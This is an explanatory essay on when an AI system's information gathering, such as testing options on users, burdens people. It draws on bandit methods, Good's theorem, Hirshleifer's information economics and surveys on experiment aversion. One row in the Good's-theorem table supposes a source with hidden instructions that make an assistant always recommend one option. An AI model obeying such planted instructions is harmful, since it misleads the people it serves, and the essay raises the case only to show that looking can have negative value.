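# When an AI system's information gathering is itself a consequential intervention

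## When does gathering information count as an intervention?

An information-gathering act is anything an agent does mainly to reduce its uncertainty, such as reading a file, querying a database, asking someone a question, or trying an option to see how it turns out. Besides taking time or money before the main decision, such an act can harm or burden someone. Medicine has long dealt with this problem, since biopsies and drug trials produce knowledge by doing something to the people who undergo them. AI systems that tutor students or advise patients raise the same problem, because the quickest way to find out what works is often to try things on the people they serve.

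*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan et al., 2026) tested a tutoring assistant in 656 conversations with 359 Dutch high-school students in the spring of 2026. The assistant had 20 teaching strategies to choose from, including Coach, in which it gave warm, step-by-step guidance, and Feynman, in which it asked the student to teach the topic back to it. Suppose such an assistant must choose between these two on thin evidence. Its credence that Coach works better (the probability it gives to that claim, which it revises as evidence comes in) might be 0.55. It could read transcripts of earlier lessons or ask the student which style helps. It could also use Coach with some students and Feynman with others, then compare the results.

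Chang and colleagues trained their system on simulated students first and then let it learn from real ones. In live use, it spent 80% of the time on exploitation, choosing the strategy that looked best so far. It spent the other 20% on exploration, drawing a strategy at random to learn about it, with better odds for strategies it rated more highly. After learning from real students, the system switched from favoring the Feynman strategy to favoring Coach. Students went on to formal practice after 28.1% of exploration sessions, compared with 19.1% of exploitation sessions and 19.6% of sessions using the company's fixed instructions. These differences were not statistically significant, so they do not show whether exploration helped or harmed these students. Consent to use the data for research came through agreements with the tutoring platform. The work can be described as both ordinary product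 improvement and an experiment on teenagers.

### How far an act reaches

Ways of gathering information differ in how much they affect the world. At the low end, an agent reads records that already exist. For example, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs from a working health coach to compare rules for when to call a tool and what style of reply to give, without changing any user's conversation.

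Existing records cannot answer every question, though. In *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) point out that a news site cannot learn whether sports or politics draws more clicks from a group of readers unless it shows that group both, at least some of the time. More data with the same imbalance does not help. Similarly, a tutor whose logs contain only coaching cannot learn from them how Feynman compares. This limit leads an agent to move from reading records toward actions with wider effects.

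Querying a service has effects outside the AI system. If the tutor requests a student's marks from the school's grading system, that system has to process the request, and whoever runs it may learn who wanted the marks and when. Asking a person takes up their time and attention, and the question can give them a new idea, but they at least know that someone is asking and can decline to answer.

People cannot decline a probe they do not know about. For example, a tutor might ask a question with no teaching purpose, only to see whether the student has been guessing. *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* (2016) mentions "slow-down experiments", in which companies study how people respond to page load times. It argues that even tests meant only to improve a technical system are increasingly experiments on humans, because they systematically vary what users experience.

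A controlled experiment intervenes most, since the experimenter decides what happens to people in order to compare the outcomes. In a randomized trial, chance determines who gets which option. The groups then differ systematically only in the option they received, so a large enough difference in outcomes is evidence about the options themselves. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, ran such a comparison in 166,000 practice sessions on a free learning platform. When students got a question wrong, some saw a hint or explanation that an algorithm had learned to prefer from earlier students' results, and others saw one picked at random. The learned choices improved student outcomes significantly. An experiment that is covert is also a probe.

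American research law draws similar lines. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with people, a human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through "intervention or interaction". The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) counts communication as interaction, and manipulating a person's environment for research purposes as intervention. A living person is also a human subject if an investigator only studies their identifiable private information. Clinical trials are a narrower category, which UNC's *Revised Common Rule Definitions* (2023) limits to studies that assign people to interventions to evaluate effects on health-related outcomes. A study that assigned users of a health app to two kinds of exercise advice could meet that definition, but a study of two ways to teach fractions would not.

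The order is based on reach, and greater reach does not always mean greater harm. A trial comparing two decent hints may hurt nobody, while a single look at a medical file can do lasting damage.

### Five kinds of effect

Gathering information is consequential when it does something besides inform the agent. The most familiar effect is to burden or harm the subject. A health app must send reminders to learn which ones work, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that repeated messages can become a burden or lose their effect as people get used to them. Repeated messages also make the data less reliable, because a missing reply may mean that the person has disengaged from the app, not that the message made no difference.

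Gathering information can also change what is being measured. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a learning system that chooses how a social network responds to abusive accounts. Its developers did not build a special consent procedure for their study, partly because of the engineering work and partly because users might act differently if they knew they were in a security study. They also expected the people who agreed to take part to be unrepresentative. A special consent procedure would have been more respectful but would have made the information worse, a common conflict in research on people.

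Some ways of gathering information remove an option. On the platform that Schmucker and colleagues studied, students cannot reattempt a true-false question, so a tutor that uses one to find out what a student knows cannot offer it again for practice. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests AI agents in artificial worlds where even reading a record can lock a fact that the agent needs to change.

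An agent can expose private facts without opening any confidential files. Data & Society's *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule* describes how researchers have found surprising correlations in public datasets that reveal sensitive information about the people in them. Similarly, a health assistant that infers a pregnancy from a user's shopping list has produced information the user may not have shared with anyone.

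The last effect is on third parties. An assistant that calls a job applicant's current employer to check a reference alerts the employer that the applicant wants to leave. Other inquiries burden people who have no part in them. *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (King, 2022) explains that classical methods for comparing two designs assume that changing one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. That assumption fails in ridesharing, because a driver whom the test sends to one passenger is not free for the next.

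### Autonomous experimentation

Worries about experiments on users grew after a controversy over those at Facebook. In February 2016, researchers on Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* project noted how little public debate there had been about a newer kind of system, which uses machine learning to run experiments with little or no human direction. That October, Bird, Barocas and colleagues described the problem in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, which became an early reference point. They thought it urgent because companies were already trying such techniques on a massive scale, and because the techniques had implications for infrastructure that large populations depend on, such as transportation and healthcare.

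By contrast, in an A/B test a company shows users one of two variants at random and compares the results. A person designs both variants. *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* (Huang and Weinstein, 2025) describes the traditional procedure, in which the experimenter also fixes the number of users and the split between variants in advance, and must keep serving the worse variant until the planned end. DoorDash, a delivery company, built a platform that instead treats the test as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs one learns only by trying them.

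The Decision Service of Agarwal and colleagues, a Microsoft system that Bird helped develop, departs further from the A/B test. It randomizes individual decisions, such as which article to show a visitor, and logs the situation, the action, the result and the probability it had assigned to that action. Each log entry can then help to score any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that would have made the same choice in the same situation. The method divides the result by the logged probability. A click on an article that the system had a one-in-ten chance of showing therefore counts as ten clicks, to stand in for the occasions when the system showed something else. In one scenario, the data needed for 21 A/B tests is enough to evaluate a billion policies. Agarwal and colleagues present it as an advantage that these policies can be tested without anyone having to approve them, run them live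 or even know of them while the data are being collected. Their example applications also include a health device that sets its owner's activity target for the coming week.

This efficiency removes a convenient point for oversight. Before an A/B test begins, a reviewer can judge whether either variant might hurt someone. With automated exploration, the reviewer may have only a list of permitted actions and a rule for randomizing among them, and the system may revise its policy every few minutes.

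Bird and colleagues grouped their questions about autonomous systems under the systems' design, their effects on users, and the possibility that common safeguards may not work on them. In the slides for their talk, they applied three established principles of research ethics to the users of such systems. Respect for persons became protecting users' autonomy, beneficence became minimizing their risk, and justice became distributing that risk fairly.

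Exploration burdens present users for the sake of future ones, and *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) asks who bears most of that burden. It measures the burden as regret, the total payoff lost by not choosing the best option from the start. In a stylized example inspired by driving directions, a standard learning algorithm served only a minority of users, and the minority's regret stayed below a fixed limit. When the algorithm also served a majority, the minority's regret grew at least in proportion to the square root of the number of users. A slight change to the example reversed the result, so that the minority gained from the majority's presence. The paper proves that no algorithm can match the better of the two outcomes in every case. More data can therefore leave some people worse off, even when a single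 policy would be best for everyone. The example is a worst case, and the effect nearly vanishes under the paper's assumptions about sufficiently varied data, but designers can't assume that exploration burdens all users equally. The survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) listed the ethics of exploration as a subject in need of more work.

### Consequential does not mean wrong

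An inquiry is not objectionable merely because it has effects, since declining to experiment also has effects, and they can be worse. *Clinical Research* (2015), on the Petrie-Flom Center's blog at Harvard Law School, discusses a company that could send half its employees letters with information about their peers and the other half letters without it, to see which work better. Many managers avoid such tests because they fear outrage when employees find out, so they follow their intuition and apply one policy to everyone. The employees are then subject to an untested policy, and nobody learns whether it was the right one. This is a good argument against treating experiments as suspect in themselves, but it does not show that the employees had no claim to be told about the test.

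Medical research has developed two requirements for cases like this. The first is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. On a widely held view, it is acceptable to assign patients to treatments at random only when such uncertainty exists. The second is approval by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it begins. Online services have no uniform equivalent. The organizers of the 2016 workshop found that some experiments meant for publication went through academic-style boards, while others went through no such board.

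Information-gathering acts differ in whether they need a justification and in what kind they need. An AI tutor that rereads its own transcripts to improve its explanations hardly needs one, as long as the students' data stay where they are. But if the tutor withholds a hint that it already rates as better, in order to measure how much worse students do without it, its operators owe those students a reason. They could point to the value of the information, meaning how much it will improve later decisions, but the students who went without the hint may not be the ones who benefit.

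## How is information valued, and when is it worth less than nothing?

To put a number on the value of information, decision theorists first assign each outcome a utility, which measures how well it serves the agent's goals. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. The value of an observation is then the expected utility of the best act chosen after the observation, minus the expected utility of the best act chosen now. In symbols:

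V = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here e is a possible result of the observation, P(e) is the agent's credence that it will get that result, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a once the agent has taken e into account. The term maxₐ means the highest value among the available acts. The sum covers every possible result because the agent must decide whether to look before it knows what it will see.

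Raiffa and Schlaifer called this kind of calculation "preposterior analysis" in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). The analyst works out the best act for each result an experiment might have, then averages over the results to value the experiment before anyone runs it. The decision theorist Ronald Howard applied the same idea to business problems in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984). He asked how much a company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal some quantity it was unsure of.

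### A known option and a new one

Suppose an AI assistant can recommend either of two options to the people it serves. The known option succeeds for 60% of people. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.3 to the new option succeeding for 80%, and a probability of 0.7 to it succeeding for 40%. The new option's expected success rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the assistant has to choose now, it should recommend the known option.

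If the assistant could find out for certain which success rate is right, it would have a 0.3 chance of learning that the new option is better and switching to it. Otherwise it would stay with the known option. Its expected success rate would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66, so perfect information is worth 0.06 successes for each later person.

If no records of the new option exist, someone has to try it. Giving it to 100 people who would otherwise have received the known option lowers the expected number of successes from 60 to 52. The group can expect to lose 20 successes if the new option is worse and gain 20 if it is better. The expected benefit to later people is 0.06 successes each, which outweighs the 8 lost successes once there are 134 of them, and some AI systems serve millions.

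A test on 100 people would almost certainly settle the question, since the higher rate would produce about 80 successes and the lower rate about 40. A test on one person would be useless by itself. A success would raise the assistant's credence in the higher rate from 0.3 to 0.46, and the new option's expected success rate to 0.58. That is still below 0.60, so the assistant would recommend the known option whatever the result. Two successes in a two-person test would raise the expected rate to 0.65, and the assistant would switch. The two-person test is worth 0.016 successes per later person. A test too small to change the assistant's decision exposes someone to the new option with no benefit to later people, unless the assistant goes on to test more people.

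Information with a positive expected value can still turn out badly. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs would add only 1/96 to that, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. In a 1967 sequel, Howard worked out how these gains vary from case to case. There is a 7 in 32 chance that learning its costs lowers the company's profit. Learning the rival bid gives it a 1 in 16 chance of losing money, which could not happen before.

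### Free information and Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility for a single decision maker. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow state this as the rule that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation it can before choosing. "Free" means that the observation requires giving up nothing of value, including time and other opportunities.

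The proof takes a few lines. Let b be the act that looks best now. Whatever result e the agent sees, it can still choose b, so the best act given e is at least as good as b:

maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ EU(b | e)

If we multiply both sides by P(e) and add up over all results, the left side becomes the expected utility of looking first. The right side becomes EU(b), because an act's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result. V is the left side minus the right side, so it cannot be negative. It is positive if at least one possible result would make some other act better than b.

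Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total net income. It can do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one regime on all of them, since it can still choose the same regime everywhere.

The idea is older than Good's paper. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher. The statistician David Blackwell, whom Zhang cites for the principle, proved that if adding random noise to one experiment's results can reproduce another's, the first experiment is at least as valuable in every decision. Observing pure noise is equivalent to not looking, so the result for free information follows.

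### When looking changes something

Good's proof uses the same probabilities, acts and utilities whether or not the agent looks. It therefore assumes that looking does not change the world, the agent's options, its goals or what other people know. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms adds that the agent must be sure it will revise its credences correctly and then choose the best act.

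To drop these assumptions, one can treat looking as an act with consequences of its own. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, rewrites the proof with "learn first" and "choose now" as separate acts. In simplified form, the value of looking becomes:

V = Σₑ P(e | look) × maxₐ EU(a | e, look) − maxₐ EU(a | don't look)

The first maximum now covers only the acts still available after looking. Both terms measure utility by the agent's present goals. If looking would change those goals, the act the agent would actually choose afterwards replaces the best act in the first term. Raiffa and Schlaifer's framework already allowed for such effects, because it makes utility depend on the experiment itself as well as on its result, the final act and the state of the world.

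Schwarz finds that Good's conclusion needs at least two further conditions. Choosing to look must not change how likely each result is, and an act must have the same prospects whether or not the agent has learned the result. Reading the plot summary of a crime novel breaks the second condition. The summary is free and accurate, but it spoils the suspense that made the book worth choosing.

The table below applies the new formula to the assistant's choice. In every row, looking reveals for certain which option is better. Choosing without looking gives 0.60 successes per person.

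| What else looking does | Successes per person after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| People trust the assistant less, so both options succeed 10 percentage points less often | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Half the time, the known option becomes unavailable | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| The source contains hidden instructions that make the assistant always recommend the new option | 0.52 | −0.08 |
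| One time in five, a supplier hears of the inquiry and withdraws both options | 0.53 | −0.07 |

How much risk the assistant can accept when it looks depends on which options it could lose. Looking is worthwhile as long as it removes the known option in fewer than three cases out of seven, because the assistant would sometimes have switched to the new option anyway. But a 1 in 11 chance of losing both options is enough to cancel the whole benefit of perfect information.

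According to Wheeler, Bayesians usually reply that supposed exceptions to Good's theorem all involve a hidden downside to learning. Once the agent counts that downside, it faces an ordinary trade-off between avoiding it and making a better choice. This is a fair defense of the theorem against every case in the table, but it makes the theorem less useful as advice, because an agent cannot know that an observation has no downside until it has predicted how the observation will affect people and systems.

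### Tests that use up what they test

Skyrms illustrates the assumption about options with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, he says he is sure the match is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. The test was accurate, but it used up the match, so the answer was no longer useful. Looking can have a similar effect without physical damage. In one of Zhang's artificial worlds for testing AI agents, reading the wrong record first cuts the best achievable chance of success from 100% to 30%.

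If Costello had owned a full box of matches, lighting one would have been sensible. He would have learned something about the others and hardly missed the one he used. Manufacturers do the same when they crush or burn a few items to test a large batch. This reasoning also supports trying the new option on 100 people for the sake of thousands, but people are not expendable. A patient who receives the worse treatment for an acute illness may have no second chance to receive the better one, however much the result helps others.

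### Information that destroys insurance

Accurate public information can also leave everyone in a community worse off, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) explained in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Suppose rain will fall on only one of two farms, with equal chances for each. The lucky farmer will harvest 100 bushels and the other none. While neither knows who will be lucky, both are glad to sign an agreement to split the harvest, which guarantees them 50 bushels each.

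Now suppose a perfect forecast becomes public before they sign. The lucky farmer no longer has a reason to share, so each farmer's prospect before the forecast is an even chance of 100 bushels or nothing. The average is still 50, but people who dislike risk prefer a certain 50. If a farmer's utility is the square root of the harvest, the agreement gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07. The gamble gives an expected utility of (10 + 0)/2 = 5, the same as a guaranteed 25 bushels. Each farmer would therefore sacrifice up to 25 of the 50 bushels to keep the forecast secret. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because ignoring the forecast does not help a farmer whose neighbor has heard it.

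The forecast does no harm if the farmers sign their insurance agreement before it comes out. Hirshleifer's argument applies most strongly where people can only trade what they already have. If the forecast comes early enough for the farmers to change what they plant, the larger harvest may make up for the lost insurance.

A similar problem could arise with a health assistant that infers a user's risk of disease. If an insurer sees the result before the user has bought insurance, the user may be unable to get a reasonable price. The inference could still be useful if it leads to early treatment, so its value depends on who else learns of it and when.

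Hirshleifer also showed that information can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to the community. In his main example, everyone owns claims to 200 units of corn if one state of the world occurs and 80 units if the other does. A person who secretly learns that the first state is coming can sell the claims that will prove worthless and end up with 333 units. The extra corn comes from the people who bought those claims. If everyone learns this at once, prices adjust and everyone keeps what they had.

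This gap can lead people to spend too much on information. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Several owners who each expect to make $90 by betting on their own horse may still pay for it together. Similarly, an AI agent working for one user could correctly calculate that a search is valuable to that user, even though the gain comes entirely from other people's losses.

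### When the agent cannot rely on what it learns

Even if looking affects nothing outside the agent, it can have negative value when the agent expects it to distort the agent's judgment. In Skyrms's example, Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will convince him that the rocks near their island are safe. Skyrms counts an experience as learning only if the agent's current credence equals the average of the credences it expects to have afterwards. The song fails this condition because Ulysses is sure that the rocks are dangerous and also sure that hearing it would make him stop believing so. He is therefore right to block it out. A learning process that an agent can rig through its own choices fails the same condition.

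Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which the agent seems to reason correctly. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, numbered 0 to 59, and an observer can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it points to 53, the observer learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even when it is odd. The reverse happens whenever the true position is even. Now suppose the observer can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is even, or for a similar bet on odd. The observer would buy neither bet without looking, but always buys the losing one after looking.

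The case depends on the observer not knowing exactly what the glance revealed. An observer who knew that it had left 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities could work out that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Ahmed and Salow leave that question open and claim only that a rule that depends on the answer is not obviously true.

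They also question the assumption that a rational agent must maximize expected utility. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose these gambles are decided by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets, and the choice affects the prize only if the ticket is among the first 11. A free hint that the ticket is among those 11 would make both choices the same: $1 million for certain, or 10 chances in 11 of $5 million. Anyone who then chose consistently would go against their original preference in one of the two cases. If such preferences are reasonable, it can be reasonable to refuse the hint.

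Ahmed and Salow defend a replacement for Good's rule that holds in these cases. Under their rule, an agent should make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent need not learn the answer. For example, a pharmacy's computer could block a dangerous combination of drugs without showing an AI assistant what else the patient takes. The assistant's recommendation would still depend on the patient's other prescriptions, but the assistant would have no private facts to reveal.

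## How strong is the case for experimenting aggressively?

The main argument for experimenting is that one test can inform decisions about any number of people. The value of the result grows with the horizon, which is the number of later decisions or people it informs, while the loss from the test stays the same. In the two-option example, the test on 100 people lost 8 expected successes but gained 0.06 per later person. With a million later people, the gain is about 60,000 successes.

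A longer horizon justifies only a slightly larger test, because the chance of a misleading result falls exponentially as the test grows. With the success rates in the example, the best size is about 110 people for a million later users and about 155 for 100 million. Kasy and Sautmann (2021) write in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* that an experimenter may disregard the welfare of participants if they are few relative to the population of interest. Widely used AI systems meet that condition better than almost any earlier experimenter.

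### Learning while serving people

An agent that treats its choices as a bandit problem can shift toward the better option while it is still learning. The usual measure of a bandit method is its regret, which after T users is

R(T) = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

where μ* is the success rate of the best option and μₜ is the success rate of the option that user t received. If the new option really succeeds for 40% of people, an assistant that gives it to a tenth of its users forever loses 20,000 successes per million users.

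Better methods explore less as they learn. In 1985, the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved how far this can go. If a method performs well whatever the true success rates are, its regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of users. Suppose the assistant no longer assumes that the new option's success rate is either 80% or 40%. If the true rate is 40%, ruling out that the new option beats the known one requires trying it on roughly

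ln T / [0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4)] ≈ 12.3 ln T

people out of T. The denominator is the average strength of the evidence from each trial. The formula gives about 170 people out of the first million and 255 out of the first billion. The share of users who bear the cost shrinks toward zero, although exploration never stops completely.

Upper confidence bound methods approach this limit by scoring each option as favorably as the evidence plausibly allows. One of them, UCB1, adds √(2 ln t / n) to an option's observed success rate, where t is the number of people so far and n is the number who received that option. Suppose the known option has succeeded for 60% of 900 people and the new one for 40% of 100. The known option scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and the new one scores 0.40 + 0.37 = 0.77, so the next person gets the new option despite its worse record.

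Thompson sampling (1933) picks each option with the probability that it is best. With the original credences, the assistant would give the first person the new option with probability 0.3. A success would raise that probability to 0.46 for the next person, and a failure would lower it to 0.125. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) proved that the method's regret also grows only logarithmically.

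A method that keeps regret low during an experiment may not identify the best option by the end. Kasy and Sautmann point out that Thompson sampling soon stops learning about options that look worse. Their alternative, exploration sampling, moves some people from the leading option to its close competitors. *Experiments for policy choice* (Kasy, 2026) reports simulations based on a study of water disinfectant prices in Zambia. With ten rounds of testing, exploration sampling left participants an average of 7.0 percentage points short of the best option, compared with 4.2 for Thompson sampling. The policy it chose afterwards fell short by 0.08 points, compared with 0.13 for Thompson sampling. A conventional test with fixed groups did worse on both measures, at 17.8 and 0.51 points. An agent that adapts its test as it learns can therefore serve both participants and later users better than one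 that runs a fixed test.

### Getting stuck without exploration

Researchers call an agent greedy if it never explores and always picks the option that looks best. In the running example, a greedy agent would never try the new option, because 52% is less than 60%. But there is a 30% chance that the new option is better, in which case everyone the agent ever serves misses a 20-point improvement.

Trying each option once does not solve the problem. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, describe the standard example, in which the better option fails on its only trial and the worse one succeeds. The better option's observed success rate is then 0%, and the worse option's can never fall that low, so the greedy agent never tries the better option again. If the true success rates are 80% and 60%, this happens 12% of the time. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning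 and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the cause is missing feedback. If the agent could see how every option would have turned out for each user, it could be greedy and still learn.

Researchers long believed that greedy agents fail in general, but the first general proof came in 2023, in *Bandit Social Learning* by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues. They showed that the agent can get stuck on an inferior option even when it starts with many observations of each option. Slivkins and colleagues then showed that a greedy agent is safe only if it knows enough about how the options are related that learning any inferior option's true success rate would reveal that the option is inferior. For example, if an agent knows that two success rates add up to 100%, learning that one is 40% reveals that the other is 60%. Few real choices come with such a rule. These proofs show that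 failure is possible in most problems, but the minimum probability of failure they guarantee can be very small.

### Untested policies also affect people

Another argument for experiments, suggested by the example of the employee letters, is that an organization that declines to compare two policies usually imposes one of them, untested, on everyone. The education company Pearson drew public criticism for showing encouraging messages in its instructional software to students at only some schools. The students who didn't see the messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had shown the messages to everyone without testing them, it might have made the software worse and received no complaints.

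According to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, the hospital system NYU Langone Health completed ten randomized tests in a year on routine practices of the kind that hospitals usually adopt untested. In one test, rewording a prompt to offer help with quitting tobacco led doctors to prescribe more medication to help patients quit. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues in a 2019 talk that health systems, schools and businesses are often ethically obligated to run such tests, because they control what happens to the people who depend on them.

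Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, investigated why people resist this argument. Across 16 studies, 5,873 participants each read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. Participants gave an average rating of 3.93 to printing the precautions on doctors' badges and 4.35 to displaying them on posters, but only 2.74 to randomly assigning patients to one or the other. Healthcare professionals reacted similarly. In four of the experiments, 18% of those who read about a random test complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy, although neither description mentioned consent.

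Critics replied in *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) that this pattern can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose people are served a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of them cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but a random choice between the two is unacceptable to 60%. The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and each person's least favorite policy. The critics estimated this for seven of the nine scenarios and found no aversion, with the experiments averaging 3.48 and the least favorite policies 3.44.

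Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) made that comparison directly in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by asking 1,955 people to rate all three decisions. In four of five scenarios, participants rated the experiment lower, on average, than their own least favorite policy. But while 44% of participants ranked the experiment as the worst of the three decisions, 37% ranked it as the best.

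The effect also depends on how researchers describe the decision. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reported seven replications with 5,200 participants and found too little evidence of a common pattern. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replied that the one exact replication did reproduce the effect, and that the other six changed too many details at once to show which change mattered. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues) reported later surveys in which, depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% of participants rated the experiment below both policies and 6% to 35% rated it above both. Aversion was weakest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people could see that experts did not yet know what worked.

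Many people, then, object to some experiments on policies they would otherwise accept, but not to experiments in general. Whether those objections are mistaken depends on what the experimenter believes. If nobody has a reason to prefer either policy, a test exposes people to nothing worse than they might have received anyway. The assistant in the running example, however, expects the new option to do worse than the known one, so only the benefit to later people can justify giving it to the 100 subjects.

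### Who bears the cost

So it matters who the later people are. Each test subject gives up 0.08 expected successes, and the gains go to others. One reply is that people who did not know whether they would come early or late would favor the test, since the average gain across all 1,000,100 people is almost 0.06. People who use a service every day also benefit from tests on earlier users. This is a reasonable defense of testing headlines or search results, but it is weaker for someone who faces a decision only once or belongs to a group that keeps going first. Raghavan and colleagues showed with their driving-directions example that a learning algorithm can also impose more regret on a minority because it serves a majority as well.

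Later users can lose too. *Beyond ATE* (2025) warns that a positive average can hide groups whom a policy harms. Suppose the new option succeeds for 87% of people in a group that makes up nine-tenths of users, but for only 17% of everyone else. Its average success rate is 80%, so the test would favor it. Among a million later users, the chance of success would then fall from 60% to 17% for 100,000 people. The assistant could avoid this by treating the two groups differently, but it would have to know which characteristic distinguishes them, and a 100-person test would include only about ten people from the smaller group.

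### When variety among users replaces exploration

Differences among users can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Suppose a tutor uses each student's age and past marks to predict which of two teaching strategies will work better for them. If the predictions differ among students, the tutor can collect data on both strategies while giving each student the one it expects to work better.

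Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that a greedy agent can learn as fast as the standard methods in such cases, up to a constant factor. Their proof covers two options whose results depend on a weighted sum of the user's characteristics. It also requires covariate diversity, meaning that however the agent's current estimates divide users between the options, the users on each side must still vary in every respect the model takes into account. They describe a similar result by Kannan and colleagues, in which small random variations in users' characteristics are enough. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 datasets, where the greedy method beat a wide range of bandit methods on more than 400. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthened the theory by showing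 that, with enough diversity, a greedy agent nearly matches the best regret rate any method could achieve on the same problem.

These results weaken the case for routine exploration in personalized services, but they do not apply to the running example. Covariate diversity rules out one option being better than the other by a fixed amount for everyone. If that is possible, the agent's estimates can favor the same option for every user, and the agent then never gets data on the other. An untried drug or teaching method presents the same difficulty. Variety also helps less when the agent cannot assume a simple formula connecting characteristics to results. Slivkins and colleagues found that a greedy agent fails on almost all problems if it assumes only that similar users get similar results.

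Bastani and colleagues offer a compromise called Greedy-First. The agent starts by giving everyone the option that looks best for them, and it begins to explore only if a statistical test finds that the resulting data are not varied enough to learn from. At that point, its operators can also drop the neglected option. This seems a better default than exploring from the start, because the operators have to show that exploration is necessary before anyone is given an option that looks worse for them.

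### Experiments that look better than they are

The horizon argument uses the agent's estimates without correcting for error. Suppose an agent considers ten new options, none of which is better than the known one. Its estimate of each option's advantage has a typical error of 5 percentage points, and it tests the option with the highest estimate. On average, that option will appear to be 7.7 points better than the known one. Across a million users, the agent would expect 77,000 extra successes that won't occur. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Choosing the option that looks best also favors experiments whose risks the agent has underestimated.

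The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate toward what similar options have achieved in the past. If the true advantages of new options usually vary by only about 2 points, the agent should shrink an estimate of 7.7 points to about 1.1. This removes the bias if the agent's prior credences are accurate. But the agent needs a record of similar experiments to know how much to shrink, and that record is shortest for its most unusual proposals.

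Advocates of experimenting can rightly answer that a large enough test would expose the exaggerated estimate. In small tests, many of the apparent winners are again just lucky, a problem known as the winner's curse. *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025) therefore stresses the need to calculate how many people a test requires before running it. Testing the winning option again on new people gives a fairer estimate but requires more subjects.

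### Harms left out of the calculation

An expected-utility calculation gives no weight to harms it leaves out. Suppose the assistant counts successes but ignores the distress that the new option causes. If the distress occurs only during the test, the expected gain over a long horizon can outweigh a great deal of it. With a million later users, the distress would cancel the expected gain only if it were as bad as 600 lost successes for each of the 100 subjects.

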